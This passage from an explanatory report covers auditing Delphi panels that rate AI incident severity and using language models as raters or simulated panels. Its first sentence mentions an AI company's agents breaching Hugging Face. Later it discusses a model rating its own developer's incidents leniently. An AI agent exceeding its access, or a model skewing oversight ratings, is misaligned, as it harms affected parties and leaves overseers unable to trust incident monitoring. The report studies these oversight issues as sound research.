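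European law doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI notified EU authorities about its agents' breach of Hugging Face, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation of such incidents. GovAI recommends requiring one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying what data developers must preserve. Adding first ratings to that data would be sensible, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

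### Can a tidy file hide a weak judgement?

A checklist may make it easier for a record to look complete while leaving something out. Logullo and colleagues say that ACCORD is not a tool for judging a study's quality. Quinlan-Davidson, Cleverley and colleagues (2025) published their completed CREDES checklist in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, with a page number beside most items. Under one item, researchers should avoid influencing the experts' judgements and should appoint an independent coordinator if there is a conflict of interest. The entry beside it is "No conflicts reported", which covers only the conflict of interest. The researchers may well have avoided influencing the experts too, but an auditor can't confirm that from the checklist.

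An auditor could establish from the backup panel's Delphi file that D reported the other deployments, that B then raised their rating from 2 to 3, and that the final median was 3, but not that 3 was the right level. B may have changed because of the deployments or because D sounded confident, and people sometimes find their reasons after they have decided. The file also wouldn't show a conversation in the corridor before the first ratings, which would make those ratings less independent than they look.

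Keeping a record can also change the ratings. A panellist who expects an audit may choose 3 instead of 2, because people are more likely to be blamed for a missed incident than for an unnecessary meeting. A jump in 3s soon after a company starts keeping detailed files would be a warning sign of this effect.

An auditor can learn more from many files than from one. With the key, the auditor could compare how far panels move towards A with how far they move towards a junior member who starts equally far from the rest. A larger shift towards A would suggest that rank matters, although A may simply have better arguments.

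The auditor could also give a second panel the evidence from 20 old files, as it stood at the time and without the original ratings. Honest raters often disagree, so one difference would mean little. But if the two panels judge alike, each should give the lower rating in about half of their disagreements. If they disagreed on all 20 files, chance alone would make the original panel lower on 16 or more only about 0.6% of the time. Such a result wouldn't show which panel was right, but it would give the company good reason to ask why its own panel sees less danger.

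## Can language models sit on the panel?

An auditor who wants a second opinion on 20 old files has to find another panel of experts. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could read all 20 within minutes. Researchers have tried using language models to rate incidents, simulate a whole panel, and help the facilitator with paperwork.

### Rating incidents

A language model rates the severity of incidents in MIT's AI Incident Tracker. In the version Mylius described in April 2025, the software calls a Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports and lists the harms. The second rates the severity of those harms without the original reports as input, because commentary in them had contributed to wrong ratings. The software stores a short justification for every decision. Spot-checks suggested that the model's ratings differed from a human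 rater's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents.

MIT now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The published evidence is the pilot study of ten incidents, in which two reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.31 for severity. MIT also ran eight models on those incidents, and several scored above 0.31 against the labels the reviewers agreed on after discussion.

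Beating 0.31 is easier than it sounds. That figure compares two people who both make mistakes, whereas the models' scores compare one rater with a label that discussion had presumably improved. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third reviewer exactly as good as the first two would score about

0.31 ÷ √((1 + 0.31) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.38

against the average of their ratings, and √0.31, or about 0.56, against a label with no errors. A model that scores 0.35 would therefore beat MIT's baseline but probably do worse than another human. Some of the models may clear the higher bar too, but ten incidents are too few to be sure.

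Models also differ in how consistently they classify the same incident. Over three runs, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent classifications 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku was among the best on severity.

The models did worst on risk levels under the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than would be expected by chance. MIT asked Opus 4.6 to analyze the disagreements and suggest clearer instructions, and Opus reached the human baseline with the new instructions. But MIT developed and tested them on the same ten incidents, so some of the improvement may disappear on new ones.

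Other researchers already use the tracker's ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents with 30 severity ratings each. If the model tends to underrate harms that journalists describe vaguely, the same error will recur throughout the dataset, and adding more incidents won't average it out.

Disagreement between different models can show which cases are doubtful, and a company could send those cases to people. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models from different developers to independently sort 6,639 incidents into categories, and treated disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. Agreement is less informative, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

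### Five personas and a mediator

In Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi, one language model replaces the whole panel by playing five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. The model also plays a mediator, who summarises the estimates and main arguments without saying whose they are. The five personas then estimate again, and the panel's result is the mean or median.

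Most risk questions have no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas on something they could check. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a benchmark (a set of test tasks, here in cybersecurity), showed the personas how other agents had done, and asked for the missing figure. For the two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents.

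These are good results, but they aren't evidence for the Delphi procedure, because the personas answered only once and had no mediator. The task is also somewhat like estimating a missing score in a table of known results. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30 or below. On one benchmark, the correlation was high partly because agents repair security flaws far more often than they detect them. Within each type of task, it averaged 0.71.

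The personas were less accurate about their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so a company shouldn't treat these ranges as 80% or 90% intervals.

### Why five copies are not five experts

Lorenz and Fritz also gave the personas the questions from SaferAI's ransomware study. In the first round, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The feedback made each model's panel nearly unanimous, but the two panels still disagreed, so at least one had converged on a wrong answer.

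A standard formula shows how little extra copies add when they share errors:

equivalent independent panellists = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of copies and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* were 0.8 (an invented figure), five copies would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent panellists, and a hundred to about 1.25.

The choice of model can greatly change the answer. One question was how many criminal groups would carry out a type of ransomware attack if they had a very capable AI model, starting from a baseline of 10. The final median was 27 for GPT-5.1, 30 for the human experts and 175 for Opus 4.1.

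For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and these simulated experts gave lower figures than its human panel. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies the probabilities and quantities, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

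The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. The humans became less certain as they considered more capable AI models, but the simulated experts did not. Some of the simulated experts' answers were hard to defend, such as a lower uplift for an AI model that could solve a harder task as well as all the easier ones. SaferAI tried a second round, found that it made little difference to quality, and used only one round.

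Nobody knows whether the humans or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. If the humans were closer, the simulated panel understated both the risk and the uncertainty, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety panel. A company can't correct for this by raising every estimate, because Opus 4.1 gave higher figures than the humans on some questions. The problem affects most of SaferAI's results, since human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of its nine risk models. Simulated experts estimated it in the other eight, and one human expert checked their figures for implausible values.

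### An ambiguous question about ransoms

Scalable Delphi's most useful result may be a disagreement between the human experts and the language models that first looked like a failure. One ransomware question was about the average ransom across successful attacks. The information sheet gave the share of victims who pay, 30%, and their average payment, $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. On each model, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, an average that includes the victims who pay nothing.

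Lorenz and Fritz discovered this by reading the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. When they reran the question and made clear that it concerned only victims who pay, all ten personas gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000. The personas' original reading was arguably the more literal one. Comparing the personas with the humans exposed an ambiguity that a single human panel might never have noticed.

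The mediator's feedback had made the problem worse. One Opus persona had read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert was "notably higher", the persona cut its estimate to $275,000 because that figure was an outlier. The other Opus personas had not mentioned the 30% in their written reasons, so the mediator could not explain the gap. The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its figure and correctly guessed why the others were lower.

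Asking nine human experts to repeat the exercise would have taken weeks. A full run of the ransomware questions took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1. At that price, a company can test a question on several models before showing it to human experts. If the backup panel's facilitator had asked a few models how they would interpret "plausible", D's and E's readings might have come up before anyone gave a rating.

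### Helping the facilitator

*A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of AI as a facilitator's assistant. The study randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups of 25. Both groups rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% of those who answered agreed with it.

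For one group, people rewrote the failed statements. For the other, AI software searched a fixed set of documents, drafted new wording, and explained each change by citing the evidence and the panellists' comments. Two researchers checked every draft before the panel voted again.

| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in round 1 | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Passed in round 2 | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
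| Net gain, as a share of failed statements | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The proportion of failed statements that passed after rewording was almost the same in both groups, although Nello and colleagues conclude that it was greater with the software. The AI-assisted group gained more statements mainly because more of its statements had failed in the first round. Neither group voted again on the old wording, so some statements might have passed without any changes. The study also didn't measure time or cost, so it can't show whether the software saved any work.

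More agreement doesn't mean the statements became more accurate, since people find it easier to agree with vague wording. The AI-assisted statements needed only four small edits, and in three of those edits a reviewer deleted a sentence beginning with "However". Those deletions may have been harmless, but in a summary of an AI incident, such a sentence could be D's warning about the other deployments. An AI-written summary therefore needs to be checked against the original comments, just as a human facilitator's does.

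### Speed, records and responsibility

Language models are fast, and a company can rerun them with new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study of ice sheets and sea levels, then gave GPT-5.1 observations made since then. Its median estimates fell by between 11% and 28%. An AI company could update a hazard rating in the same way whenever engineers learn something new.

Because language models are easy to rerun, a company could also keep only the answer it finds convenient. If each run has a 20% chance of putting an incident below the escalation threshold, ten runs have an 89% chance of producing at least one such result. The company should log every run, along with the model version, the instructions and the evidence. It should also keep the reasoning traces, because the $165,000 starting point didn't show up in the Opus personas' written reasons.

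A simulated panel can draw only on its training data and the file. If the backup file leaves out the other deployments, all five personas will miss them, whereas D knows about them from work. Speed and Metwally found a similar limit in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and six clinicians the same 20 statements about insomnia. The model and the clinicians leaned the same way on 95% of the statements, but the model's reasons didn't reflect practical experience. Speed and Metwally did this work at Google, which makes Gemini. Leaning the same way is also a loose test, since it wouldn't distinguish a severity rating of 4 from a 5.

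Responsibility is harder to solve, because a model can generate an explanation for its rating but can't be held to account for it the way a human panellist can. Human panellists can declare a conflict of interest, answer an auditor's questions and face consequences for hiding something. If a panel includes a model, a named person has to decide whether to rely on its rating.

A developer's model could also rate that developer's incidents too leniently. MIT's tracker uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to rate incidents, including those that involve Claude. MIT could test for leniency by swapping the developers' names in a set of reports and checking whether the ratings change, although a model might still recognise a famous case.

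A company could use a competitor's model instead, but it would then have to send that competitor confidential logs. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, avoid this. Two of them, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the frontier models on Lorenz and Fritz's benchmarks, and Kimi K2.5 was also one of the two strongest models in MIT's pilot.

The evidence so far supports using language models to test questions, organise comments and provide a second opinion, but not to replace panellists or cast votes. Newer models may estimate better than the ones in these studies. As with provisional ratings, panellists should see a model's rating only after giving their own.

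Models could be especially useful for incidents that no human panel would otherwise see. Suppose duty raters send 30 of a year's 100 incidents to the panel. Three different models could read the other 70, and a person could recheck any that at least one model rates 3 or higher. The models should be able to add incidents to the panel's list but not remove them. A false alarm would take a few minutes of someone's time, but a model that could close cases might make the same mistake on every similar incident. The panel would still need its random sample of low-rated incidents, because the models and the duty raters may miss the same things.
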